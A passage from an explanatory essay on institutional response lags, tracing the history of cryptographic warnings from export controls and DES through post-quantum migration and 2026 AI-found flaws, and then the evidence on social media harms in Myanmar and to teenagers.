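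The recognition lag was therefore five months if the April 1977 visit counts as official recognition, eight if Meyer's letter does, and seventeen if the first secrecy orders do. All three lags are very short, but even the shortest was too long if lock-in came in November 1976, when libraries around the world received the paper. The NSA could have acted in time only by stopping the research before publication, which it had no legal power to do.

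### Export controls and the Clipper chip

The government could still control products. Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports as munitions. From 1992 it readily approved programs with 40-bit keys, which are strings of 40 ones and zeros. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the encryption on a message from the export version of the Netscape browser this way, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers for eight days.

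Export rules were hard to apply to software. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991, and copies quickly appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because the rules did not cover books.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen with a warrant. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves could read it. The receiving chip checked a 16-bit code in the block and would not work if the code was wrong.

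Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could get past this check by sending random blocks. About one in 65,536 would pass by chance, and finding one took his test device about 42 minutes. A criminal willing to wait could then use the government's cipher to send messages the government couldn't read. The wait made this impractical for ordinary phone calls. The flaw also mattered less than the fact that buying a Clipper chip was voluntary, and very few people outside the government bought one.

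In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that US export rules on encryption restricted free speech. By June a survey led by George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. On 14 January 2000 the government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most customers.

This was a defeat for the NSA, but it had taken 23 years. Software companies often sold one weak version everywhere rather than maintain two, so the rules probably weakened encryption inside the United States as well. The delay may have helped the NSA a lot, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay the rules caused, because few customers asked for encryption before people began to shop online.

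### Whether the spread of encryption was a danger

Many experts thought that restricting encryption was more dangerous than letting it spread. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It accepted that police and spies would lose information, but encryption also prevents crime, for example by protecting bank transfers and trade secrets. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, so it is hard to argue that seeing the secret evidence would have changed their minds.

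The export controls also did harm. In 2015, 15 years after they had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak RSA keys introduced to comply with them. An attacker could trick some browsers into using one of these keys and then break it with about $100 of rented computing.

Some evidence supports the NSA's side of the argument too. Criminals do use encryption to hide from the police, and ransomware uses public keys to encrypt victims' files so that only the attacker's private key can decrypt them. Adam Young and Moti Yung described that kind of extortion in 1996, long before it became common. But the NSA could still eavesdrop. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, it was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included influencing companies to make their products easier to break.

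The NSA correctly predicted that strong encryption would spread. People still disagree about whether its spread was harmful, so it would be wrong to count the case as either a miss or a false alarm.

### DES and the price of breaking a code

In January 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified government data. Banks soon used it too. DES has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion (2⁵⁶) possible keys. The NSA had persuaded IBM, which designed DES, that this key length was enough.

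Diffie and Hellman disagreed. In June 1977 they estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would try every key in 20 hours and cost $20 million. Only a government was likely to spend so much, but they expected the price to fall. In 1981 Diffie raised the estimate to $50 million for a machine that took two days. In 1993 Michael Wiener, a Canadian engineer, published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average.

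The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, finally built a machine in July 1998 for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found its first key in 56 hours, though an average search would have taken more than four and a half days.

The 1977 estimate seems to have been too low. Diffie and Hellman's machine would have tested 50,000 keys a second for each dollar spent. The Foundation's machine tested about 360,000, only seven times as many, although chips had improved far more than that in 21 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Diffie and Hellman, because they assumed mass production and the Foundation built a single machine. Even so, the officials who thought DES safe for a while had a reasonable case in 1977. They no longer had one by 1993, but NIST still renewed the standard that year. It published a replacement in November 2001 and withdrew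 DES in May 2005.

### MD5 and SHA-1

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. When people sign a file digitally, they sign its fingerprint. An attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision) can therefore get someone to sign a harmless file and attach the signature to a harmful one. Finding a collision in a good hash function with an *n*-bit fingerprint takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, which is 2⁶⁴ for MD5's length and 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1's.

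Hans Dobbertin, a German cryptographer, found a collision in the core of MD5 in 1996. He had to change the function's starting values, so it was not a full collision, but he recommended that people stop using MD5 where collisions mattered. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues in China announced full collisions in August 2004. In December 2008 a team including Alexander Sotirov and Marc Stevens used about 200 PlayStation consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

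In 2012 security companies discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature and pass Flame off as a Windows update. Microsoft sent out a general block on MD5 certificates in February 2014.

Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on SHA-1 in February 2005 that needed about 2⁶⁹ steps, 2,048 times fewer than a brute-force search, but nobody could yet afford to run it. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel that a collision would cost $173,000 by 2018. Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced one in February 2017 and estimated that the heaviest part of the work would cost about $110,000 on the cheapest rented computers. In 2022 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030.

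| | First credible attack | Deciding evidence | Withdrawal | Lag from first attack | Lag from deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | June 1977 | July 1998 | May 2005 (NIST) | 27 years 11 months | 6 years 10 months |
| MD5 | May 1996 | August 2004 | February 2014 (Microsoft) | 17 years 9 months | 9 years 6 months |
| SHA-1, all federal uses | February 2005 | February 2017 | December 2030 (NIST) | 25 years 10 months | 13 years 10 months |
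| SHA-1, web certificates | February 2005 | February 2017 | January 2017 (Chrome) | 11 years 11 months | Withdrawn 1 month before |

The longest lag, in replacing DES, was not the most harmful. There is no publicly known case of a thief robbing anyone by searching for a DES key, whereas Flame's makers exploited MD5 at least five years after full collisions were public. The last line of the table shows the only clear case of users moving in time, with four weeks to spare. A few browser makers could force that change by refusing old certificates, but nobody has similar power over the payment terminals, factory equipment and archives that use old algorithms.

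SHA-1 also shows that experts can forecast an algorithm's decline quite well when it depends mainly on the price of computing. They do worse when someone may find a better method of attack. Gardner's 1977 column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit RSA number, which Rivest expected to take 40 quadrillion years to factor. About 600 volunteers factored it in April 1994.

### Shor's algorithm and the shrinking quantum computer

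In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Half of four is two, and 7 squared is 49, which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. The method sometimes fails, and one then starts again with a number other than 7.

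For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and it can process a great many powers together in a way that reveals the pattern's length. A similar calculation breaks Diffie and Hellman's method and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer, related method with shorter keys.

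Qubits make frequent errors, so a useful quantum computer needs many extra qubits to correct them. In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take about a billion qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå lowered the estimate to 20 million qubits running for eight hours, and in May 2025 Gidney lowered it to under a million running for less than a week. The 2025 reduction came partly from allowing more time, since 20 million qubits for eight hours and one million for a week are nearly the same amount of work. But builders struggle to make enough qubits, so a smaller, slower machine is likely to be built sooner.

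The NSA published guidance on preparing for quantum computers in 2015, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Time to Prepare US National Security Systems (NSS) for Quantum Computing Risks*. This official recognition came 21 years after Shor's warning. The lag was not obviously too long, because in 1994 nobody had a quantum computer of any useful size or an agreed replacement for RSA.

NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA create digital signatures. People call these algorithms post-quantum cryptography, although they run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

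### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether a migration is late. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to migrate, and *z* the number of years until someone has a machine that can break the old code. If

*x* + *y* > *z*,

then an enemy will be able to read some of the data while they still need to be secret. The reason is that an enemy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The NSA's advisory of December 2026, quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, states that adversaries are already doing this.

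Nobody knows *z*. GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), an assessment by Congress's auditors, reports that some experts predicted in November 2024 that such a machine might exist in 10 to 20 years. Counted from December 2026, that is 8 to 18 years.

Migration time also varies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the NSA has said new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, which carry classified or military information. If those 20 years began in 2022, when NSA (2022) announced its post-quantum requirements, about 16 are left, while an agency that finishes at the end of 2030 needs only four more years.

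| Example | *x* | *y* | *x* + *y* | If *z* = 8 | If *z* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password that changes every few weeks | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 years to spare | 14 years to spare |
| Ten-year secrets, fast agency | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 years late | 4 years to spare |
| Ten-year secrets, slowest military systems | 10 | 16 | 26 | 18 years late | 8 years late |
| Medical records, kept private for 50 years | 50 | 4 | 54 | 46 years late | 36 years late |

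If every date between 8 and 18 years were equally likely, the fast agency would have a 60 per cent chance of being late. The slowest military systems are late even at 18 years.

The inequality also implies that a message sent *t* years from now is safe only if *t* + *x* is no more than *z*. If secrets must last ten years and a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives in eight, even messages sent over the past two years are at risk, and later migration cannot protect any that an enemy has recorded. Lock-in therefore happens message by message, much as it happened year by year with CFCs.

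Signatures are less urgent. A forger needs a quantum computer when forging the signature, so *x* is close to zero for most signatures. The exceptions are signatures that devices will check for decades, such as those on a satellite's software.

### The deadlines before December 2026

In 2022 the NSA aimed to have post-quantum algorithms fully implemented in national security systems by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). New purchases for those systems must meet the NSA's post-quantum requirements from 1 January 2027, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026).

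On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set earlier dates for other important federal systems. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave quantum computers and the recording of messages as the reasons for the order. According to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026), it requires high-value and high-impact systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier deadline for key agreement fits Mosca's reasoning, since key agreement protects messages that an enemy can record today.

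### AI finds new attacks

Alspach (2026) points out in *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* that most preparations assumed a quantum computer would break the old codes. In 2026, however, AI systems began to find weaknesses by doing mathematics. HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, left the American standards competition after the AI company Anthropic reported in July that one of its models had helped to find a flaw in it (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI speeds up Europe's post-quantum encryption race*, 2026).

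On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, produced with help from unreleased models. One gives a quantum algorithm that is faster than earlier ones against some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic still considered both standards among the strongest available, but had less long-term confidence in the kind of lattice they use. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

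The more serious findings are still secret. On 2 December ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the three American agencies that lead on cybersecurity, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

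Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects two more specific clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves may be vulnerable to an attack that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack faster than the design allows, even one that needs more computing power than anyone has, so neither clue shows that anyone can read ordinary internet traffic.

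### Which timetables changed

Companies brought their migration dates forward within days. Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, reports that Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027. On 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that issue website certificates.

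Governments mostly made their language more urgent without changing their deadlines. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately, but the January 2027 purchasing deadline was already in place (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The dates in June's executive order have not changed either. But NIST has said it will soon issue a faster schedule for retiring the old algorithms, according to Soghoian.

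| System | Earlier date | Date as of 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027 |
| Important federal systems, key agreement | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |
| Important federal systems, signatures | 31 December 2031 | Unchanged |
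| NIST's retirement of the old algorithms | Under review | Earlier schedule promised |

The discoveries also change *z* in Mosca's inequality to the time until anyone can break the code by any method, which is at most the wait for a quantum computer and may be much shorter. If an ordinary computer could feasibly break P-256 next year, *x* + *y* would exceed *z* for nearly every organization that relies on it. Migrating early is sensible even though the evidence is secret, because these organizations had to migrate anyway.

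However, Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline, because it would lack the years of planning and testing that companies put into fixing the Year 2000 date problem. This is a good reason to start with key agreement and the most sensitive systems, and to use the old and new methods together during the change, so that a flaw in one does not expose everything.

### The NSA returns to controlling research

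The NSA is again considering limits on cryptographic research, almost fifty years after Meyer's letter. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that the agency's proposals include security clearances for sensitive work at AI companies and letting the NSA see any significant code-breaking result first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

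The NSA is in a stronger position than it was in 1977. Only a few companies have the most capable models, and so far they have cooperated, whereas Inman had to persuade academics all over the country. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions. The NSA also has the findings before they are published this time.

Christopher Soghoian, a security researcher, told Reuters that the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the same work: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The history of GCHQ and export controls supports him over the long run. But a short delay could still help the NSA if it gave users time to replace the weak codes before an enemy found the flaw.

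The delay would have to be long enough for organizations to migrate. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. Ninety days after the 2 December announcement is 2 March 2027, which is before Chrome's deadline and long before most organizations can migrate. The time left may be even shorter, because the American companies made their discoveries some time before the announcement.

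## Social media and its harms

People have warned about many harms from social media, so no single set of dates covers them all. Two are worth following separately: incitement to violence and harm to teenagers' mental health. Myanmar is the best-documented example of incitement. The warnings there were specific, and the company that received them later admitted it had been slow. Governments have acted to protect teenagers' mental health on evidence that many experts consider weak.

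### The warnings about Myanmar

Myanmar came online suddenly. According to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), only 1.1 per cent of the population used the internet in 2012. The next year the government let in foreign telephone companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. Mobile operators let their customers use Facebook without paying for data, so for many people Facebook was effectively the internet.

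Myanmar already had a history of religious violence. In 2012, clashes in Rakhine State between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, killed scores of people and drove 140,000 from their homes. Aela Callan, an Australian film-maker studying the hate speech around those clashes, met Facebook's head of communications and policy in November 2013 to alert him to it. He referred her to colleagues who worked on internet access and on relations with charities, and she said none of them could deal with the problem.

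A warning came in July 2014, when a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere and set off riots in Mandalay. Two men died. The government briefly blocked Facebook and then agreed to report false stories to the company by email. Chris Tun, a consultant who helped to arrange this, found that officials had to translate the posts into English first.

The researcher Matt Schissler sent Facebook examples of hateful pages during 2014 and gave a talk at its headquarters in March 2015. David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, gave another in May. Facebook had about four Burmese-speaking reviewers that year for 7.3 million active users in Myanmar.

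In August 2017, three years and nine months after Callan's meeting, Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded with mass killings, rape and arson. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country.

### How much Facebook contributed

In March 2018 the head of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's more cautious written report to the UN Human Rights Council that August called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective", but said someone still needed to examine how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

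*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), a later study by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. The investigators concluded that the army had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's software also amplified the hatred, because it promoted whatever drew the most reactions. In 2014, for example, Facebook created stickers with a message of peace for a campaign by local activists, and people posted them under hateful content. The software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the content to more people. Facebook later began paying websites according to how many clicks and views their articles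 drew. In 2015, six of the ten websites in Myanmar with the most engagement on Facebook belonged to legitimate news organizations, but by 2018 none of the top ten did.

Amnesty International's most precise figure, from an internal Facebook document of 2020, is that more than 70 per cent of the views of a video by an anti-Rohingya monk came from Facebook's automatic recommendations. This is only indirect evidence about 2017. For that year, Amnesty relies mainly on the recollections of activists and aid workers. The UN mission had no information about how the software worked.

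Facebook messages seem to have set off some violence directly. In September 2017, chain messages told Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack, and mobs then attacked Muslim houses and a mosque in two towns. The army's violence is harder to link to Facebook, since the army had its own plans and did not need Facebook to tell it whom to attack. Facebook more plausibly helped the army by building public support. *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (Schissler, 2024) argues that most accounts focus too narrowly on posts about the Rohingya and neglect other ways in which Facebook may have helped to cause the violence.

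Facebook could have acted without settling any of this, because its rules already banned the posts and hiring more Burmese speakers would have cost little relative to its 2017 profit of $15.9 billion.

### Facebook's admission

On 15 August 2018, Reuters reported that it had found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still on Facebook. The next day Facebook said it had been "too slow" to prevent misinformation and hate speech in Myanmar, according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. On 27 August, the day the UN mission's report came out, Facebook removed the accounts of senior military figures, including the army's commander-in-chief.

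In a statement of 5 November 2018, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook accepted an outside review's finding that it had not done enough before that year. By then it had 99 reviewers who spoke the local languages, and its systems found 63 per cent of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, up from 13 per cent in late 2017. That percentage excludes hate speech that nobody caught. Independent checks have also become scarcer because the military coup of February 2021 made monitoring much more difficult, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*.

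If Facebook is the body with power to act, the recognition lag was four years and nine months and the action lag was 11 days. Dating recognition to July 2014, when Myanmar's government blocked the site, would cut the recognition lag to eight months, but the block was brief and the government's army later ran the hate campaign. Myanmar was a miss on either date, because effective action came a year after the killings.

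### Who noticed the harm to teenagers

The American Academy of Pediatrics gave an early warning about mental health on 28 March 2011, when it published a report that described "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a great deal of time on social media. Critics replied that the studies behind the term were weak, so it is debatable whether the warning was credible enough to be the starting point for measuring how long society took to notice the harm.

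The psychologist Jean Twenge made a stronger case in August 2017, in the *Atlantic* article *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* She pointed out that depression and loneliness among American teenagers had begun to climb around 2012, when smartphones became common. That November she and her colleagues published an analysis of surveys of about 500,000 teenagers, in which those who spent more time on screens reported more symptoms of depression. Some parents were already organizing that year, including a group in Texas that launched a pledge to keep smartphones from children until they were about 14.

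Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, brought the argument to a much wider audience with *The Anxious Generation* in March 2024. He argued that phones had replaced a childhood of play with one spent online, and he called for keeping children off social media until 16.

### Facebook's own research

Facebook's researchers had also noticed harm by December 2017, when two of them wrote on the company's website that people who spend a lot of time passively reading posts tend to feel worse afterwards, while those who talk to friends tend to feel better.

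Facebook kept its more worrying findings to itself until September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A 2019 slide about Instagram, which the company owns, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

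Facebook replied that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It also said that among girls who struggled with the 11 other problems it had asked about, more thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. This is a fair objection to the headline, but the finding still matters because girls who already feel bad about their bodies most need protection. The larger weakness is that the research relied on what teenagers thought Instagram did to them, and people are often wrong about why they feel bad.

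In 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, also ran a pilot experiment. People who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings unsealed in November 2025. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. It says the method was flawed.

### The dispute over correlations

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare how much teenagers use social media with how they feel. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University pointed out in January 2019 that researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways and may report only the most striking results. They ran the analyses systematically on data from 355,358 teenagers. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a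 perfect one. Eating potatoes regularly had a similar association with well-being.

Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues objected in 2022 that this average mixed social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they found correlations of very roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which would explain 1 to 4 per cent of the variation.

A correlation of any size does not establish the cause. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a review of Haidt's book that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or in different ways. A 2025 study by Jason Nagata and colleagues offers some evidence that this is not the full explanation. It followed nearly 12,000 American children from age nine or ten and found that a rise in a child's social media use predicted slightly more symptoms of depression a year later, but more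 symptoms did not predict a later rise in use. Something else, such as trouble at school, could still have caused both changes.

### When Facebook came to college

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before it admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) treated this college-by-college spread as a natural experiment, combining the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of students' health.

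The method compares changes in depression at colleges with and without Facebook. If depression rises by four percentage points at a college that has just got Facebook, and by two points over the same period at a college still waiting for it, the estimated effect is two points. The estimate is right only if depression would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges. Braghieri and colleagues tested that assumption by allowing early and late colleges to follow different steady trends, and by comparing students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time.

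"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival on campus worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job, and equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent. It was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus, which suggests that social comparison was part of the cause.

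The best evidence on what happens when a whole community joins a network comes from Facebook's early spread through colleges. But *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook had no feed and no general photo sharing at the time. Today's platforms could easily be worse, or harmful in other ways. College students are also older than the children whom governments now want to protect.

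### Paying people to stop

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

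| | Improvement from five more weeks off | Compared with the average psychological intervention (0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 standard deviations | 22% |
| Instagram | 0.041 standard deviations | 15% |

An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The Instagram result is also less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

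Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The experiment's more serious limitation is that participants left the platforms individually while their friends stayed. They also spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compared using Facebook and Instagram with using those apps.

Smaller trials disagree with one another. Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten of them in 2025, with 4,674 participants in all, and found no significant effect of giving up social media on mood or life satisfaction. This does not contradict the larger experiment, because a simple trial with two equal groups would need about 8,700 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.060 standard deviations.

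Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual correlational methods to their own data and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a good reason to give the experiments more weight than the surveys, even though none of the large experiments included children.

### How a small average can hide serious harm

An average effect of about 0.041 standard deviations could arise in several ways. Instagram could make everyone very slightly less happy. Or 5 per cent of users could get worse by 0.82 standard deviations, a serious decline, while the rest do not change. Or 60 per cent could lose 0.2 while the other 40 per cent gain 0.2.

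A small decline in everyone's mental health can substantially increase the number of people who need urgent treatment. Suppose that mental health scores follow a bell curve and that the worst 2 per cent of people need urgent treatment. If everyone's mental health worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share who need it rises to about 2.45 per cent. In a population of a million, that is 4,500 more people, an increase of more than a fifth.

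These calculations show only that serious harm is possible, and the evidence that it happens comes from comparing groups. Braghieri and colleagues found the largest effects among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits already put them at risk, and those students also received more diagnoses of depression and took more antidepressants. In the deactivation experiment, the improvement from leaving Instagram came from women under 25, while the improvement from leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. The Facebook result fits poorly with the idea that social media is mainly a danger to the young. The researchers had not planned either comparison, so both results could be due to chance.

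Social media seems to harm adults slightly on average, and some vulnerable users much more. Nobody has a good causal estimate of its effect on children under 16.

### From an advisory to age limits

On 23 May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory saying that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. It cited the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Like Hugh Cumming, who held the same office when leaded petrol went on sale, Murthy could warn people but not regulate the product. In December a National Academies committee reviewed the research and found too little support for the claim that social media had changed the health of teenagers as a whole.

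Several American states passed age limits or parental-consent rules, but courts blocked a number of them on free-speech grounds. Australia went further with a law, passed in late November 2024, that requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It does not punish children or their parents, but a platform that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. In June 2026 the government announced plans to double the maximum.

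Other governments moved towards similar laws without waiting for results. By June 2026 they included Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

### The first results from Australia

The Australian regulator published its first data from a two-year study on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the main figures.

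| Share of Australian under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used it without an account of their own | 33.5% | 39.4% |

The last line is the difference between the other two, and assumes that everyone with an account used it. The number of accounts fell by about a fifth, but more than half of that fall seems to have come from children who kept using social media without an account. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

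A University of Newcastle team got similar results when it surveyed 408 teenagers before the ban and three months after. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms, some with fake accounts and some through friends or family. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. If the younger group's use would otherwise have risen too, the law reduced it somewhat more than the small fall suggests. The sample is too small to put much weight on this comparison.

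Some critics had expected children to move to other online services. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22 per cent were on Pinterest, but that the regulator found no significant change in the use of AI chatbots. The government defended the law by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is reasonable, since a rule that many people break can still change what parents allow, but three months is too short to judge whether this one has. These figures don't measure mental health, so they cannot show whether children are better off.

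### The American verdicts

U.S. federal law largely protects social media platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs in many lawsuits challenged design features instead, such as feeds that never end.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. New Mexico had won a verdict the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). That case was chiefly about the sexual exploitation of children rather than addiction.

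The Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. The sum is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of other plaintiffs have similar claims.

The verdict is weak evidence about the scientific dispute, because a civil jury decides whether a product probably harmed one person. The jury can be right about that person even if the average effect on users is close to zero.

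### Why governments acted before researchers agreed

Publicity seems to have influenced governments more than science did. The correlations were much the same in 2024 as in 2019, and the new experiments pointed to small effects. But between those years, Haugen's documents had persuaded many people that Facebook knew about the harm and hid it, and slides written by the company's own staff were easier to understand than a dispute about statistics.

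Haidt's book had an unusually direct effect in Australia. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said his wife read it and told him to do something. He commissioned a draft state law in May 2024, and on 10 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a national one. In October, more than 140 academics and other experts argued in an open letter that a ban was too blunt an instrument. Parliament passed the law about a week after the government introduced it. Polls showed that most Australians supported it, and the companies that would have to implement it were foreign.

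Governments also had a reasonable argument for not waiting. Parliament can repeal an age limit that proves pointless, but a child who has been harmed doesn't get those years back. On the other side, some isolated teenagers, such as gay teenagers in small towns, find support online that they cannot get elsewhere. Which argument is stronger depends on how much harm social media does, so the case for precaution still requires a scientific estimate of that harm.

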